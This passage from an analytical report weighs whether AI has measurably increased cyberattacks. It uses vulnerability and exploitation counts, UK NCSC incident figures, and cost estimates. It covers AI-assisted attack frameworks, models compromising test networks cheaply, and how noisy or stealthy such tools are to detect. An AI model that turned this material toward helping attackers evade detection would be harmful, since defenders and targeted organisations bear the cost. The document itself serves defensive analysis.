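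On these figures, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that were exploited held steady at 1.4 per cent, but the number exploited at least doubled, with six weeks of the year left. That share of 100,000 is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total, which must have been below 50,000, is under 700. At the same pace, the full year would bring about 114,000 recorded vulnerabilities and 1,600 exploited ones.

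The steady share is surprising. If AI had mainly found obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the number exploited would have stayed near 700 and the share would have halved to 0.7 per cent. The share for 2026 may still rise, since attackers have had only a few weeks to use flaws recorded in November.

Yet British officials said in early November that experts hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities. The two statements are compatible if the officials meant the total amount of exploitation and VulnCheck counts how many distinct flaws are exploited. Such a count includes a flaw only once, even if attackers use it against 2,000 companies. If attackers used 700 flaws an average of 100 times each in one year and 1,400 flaws an average of 50 times each in the next, they would make 70,000 attacks in both years, but defenders would have twice as many urgent patches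 to install in the second.

The total also depends on how software projects record vulnerabilities. Horne said that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The 2026 total is roughly 9,500 a month, so if each of those patches had its own entry, this one project would account for about a tenth of a typical month's entries. If a few large projects began recording small flaws more strictly, the total could rise without any software becoming less secure.

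### What Britain's incident counts cover

The annual review covers September 2025 to August 2026. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases (18 per cent of the reports) and rated 80 incidents (4 per cent of the reports) as nationally significant.

It is very doubtful that attacks fell by more than half, although the agency's count of nationally significant incidents dropped from 204 in the previous review to 80. TechRound reports that Horne described the number as "fairly steady" at a conference in April 2026. At the earlier rate of 17 a month, the agency would have had about 119 incidents by the end of March, far more than the 80 it later gave for the whole year. The agency may have changed how it classifies or groups incidents, so the two totals shouldn't be used to measure a trend.

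Other British figures are also hard to reconcile. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a figure two and a half times the 80 significant incidents of every kind in a full year. Most of the 200 must therefore have fallen below the threshold for national significance. The NCSC's Early Warning service also alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise, more than four for every report the incident team received. Some of those alerts were probably false alarms, and others may have stopped an attack early, but the difference suggests that the reports cover only some of the attacks.

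AI's effect is no easier to detect in cost figures. The review cites an estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from one attack in 2025, equal to 1.3 per cent of that total. A few attacks of this size could hide a modest change due to AI or be mistaken for one.

The review has more detail on how attackers get in. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways: exploiting an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote-access service. These methods are old, which supports the agency's view that AI hasn't yet changed the kind of attack. But an AI agent would also try them first, so the figure doesn't show how many attackers used one.

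### Why the counts can't isolate AI

An incident team usually sees only what reached the victim's network: logins, commands, files and traffic. A command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The best-documented cases became known because Anthropic had records of its own users, or because investigators found files that the attackers had left on servers, as in the firewall campaign and the Mexican breach. Such cases over-represent attackers who use a monitored service or secure their own systems poorly, since a careful group with a private model would leave neither kind of evidence.

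Counts of AI-assisted attacks also need to separate additional attacks from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month and the share involving AI rises from 5 to 30 per cent. AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold, from 50 to 300, while the total stays the same. This may be why the NCSC could report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within weeks of officials saying that exploitation hadn't risen in step with vulnerabilities. Such a rise is good evidence of adoption but little evidence of uplift. The agency also gave no figure for the rise, and some of it could come from investigators learning to recognise the popular frameworks.

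Reporting rules may also change. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reporting would eventually produce better data, but in the first year recorded AI incidents would jump from almost none simply because people had begun to report them.

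A comparison group would solve much of this, as it does in an uplift trial, but researchers can't observe 2026 without AI. The nearest substitute might be to compare attackers' activity before and after the release of a strong open-weight model or a free framework, over a period too short for much else to change. Researchers would still need a measure of activity that doesn't depend on victims' reports, such as the number of attempted attacks on decoy systems.

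### Defenders' use of AI

Defenders use the same models, so the number of breaches can stay the same even when attacks increase. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 10 per cent succeed, there are 100 breaches. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 while defenders use it to cut the success rate to 6.7 per cent, there are still about 100. A flat number of breaches could therefore mean that AI has had no effect, or that it has greatly helped both attackers and defenders.

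According to the Cabinet Office, two government pilots have helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. One project, planned as a four-week trial, found hundreds of possible problems after it moved to live systems. The government has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents. The combined £130 million is less than 1 per cent of the estimated annual cost of attacks, so the spending would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 1 per cent for one year.

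Finding flaws faster most helps the organisations that can already patch quickly. When a supplier publishes a patch, attackers learn roughly where the flaw was, and customers who haven't installed the patch are worse off than before. Suppose a company can install 200 patches a month and its suppliers release 150. If AI doubles the releases to 300, the company's backlog grows by 100 a month, and after six months it has 600 publicly described flaws that it hasn't fixed. This would widen the divide that the NCSC predicted in 2025.

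The agency's staff differ in emphasis on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they run the systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It says defenders will need investment and discipline to realise this advantage. In September, David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

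Chismon argues that an attacker's agent gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and that a failure usually has little consequence for the attacker. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. It also works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the very disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each risky step. The need for human attention also limited attackers before they had agents, but defenders can't do without it as easily.

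Both views can be right over different periods. Control of the network helps defenders little until they can use it quickly, and Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for analysts. His argument seems the better guide for the next year or so, at least for ordinary companies. Software makers and well-funded governments may do better, because much of their work is finding flaws, which also gives a model clear feedback.

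### Two explanations for the gap

Models can now take over a hardened test network for less than $200, yet Britain's incident figures show no clear surge in attacks. One explanation is that deployment costs still hold attackers back. The strongest models are behind safeguards, and to succeed, an attacker still needs a suitable victim, a way to stay unnoticed and a way to profit. The forum members Hughes and colleagues studied finished their AI projects but couldn't make money from them, which fits this explanation well.

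The other explanation is that the harm is still to come or has gone unnoticed. Delay alone could account for much of the gap. The review year ended on 31 August 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported, so the review's figures couldn't have captured either. Attackers also need time to learn a new tool, and victims need time to discover and report a breach.

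Under-detection is more plausible for espionage than for ransomware, because spies try to stay hidden while ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. A large hidden wave of successful ransomware attacks is therefore unlikely. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, which makes it less likely that those tools have caused many hidden intrusions at well-monitored companies. This is much weaker evidence about companies that nobody monitors, or about attackers who have built quieter tools. The agency also warns that future frameworks may be designed to prioritise stealth.

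Delay and deployment cost together probably explain most of the gap up to August 2026. Deployment cost has since become a weaker explanation because attackers' costs have fallen, which the NCSC attributes largely to cheap open models and ready-made frameworks.

The explanations also imply different outcomes for 2027. If the main obstacle is restricted access to models, attacks should increase when open-weight models become as capable as the Astra models. If the obstacle is turning break-ins into money, break-ins could multiply while criminal income barely changes. If many intrusions have gone unnoticed, investigators will start finding ones that began in 2026, so it will be worth recording when the intruder first got in as well as when the intrusion was reported.
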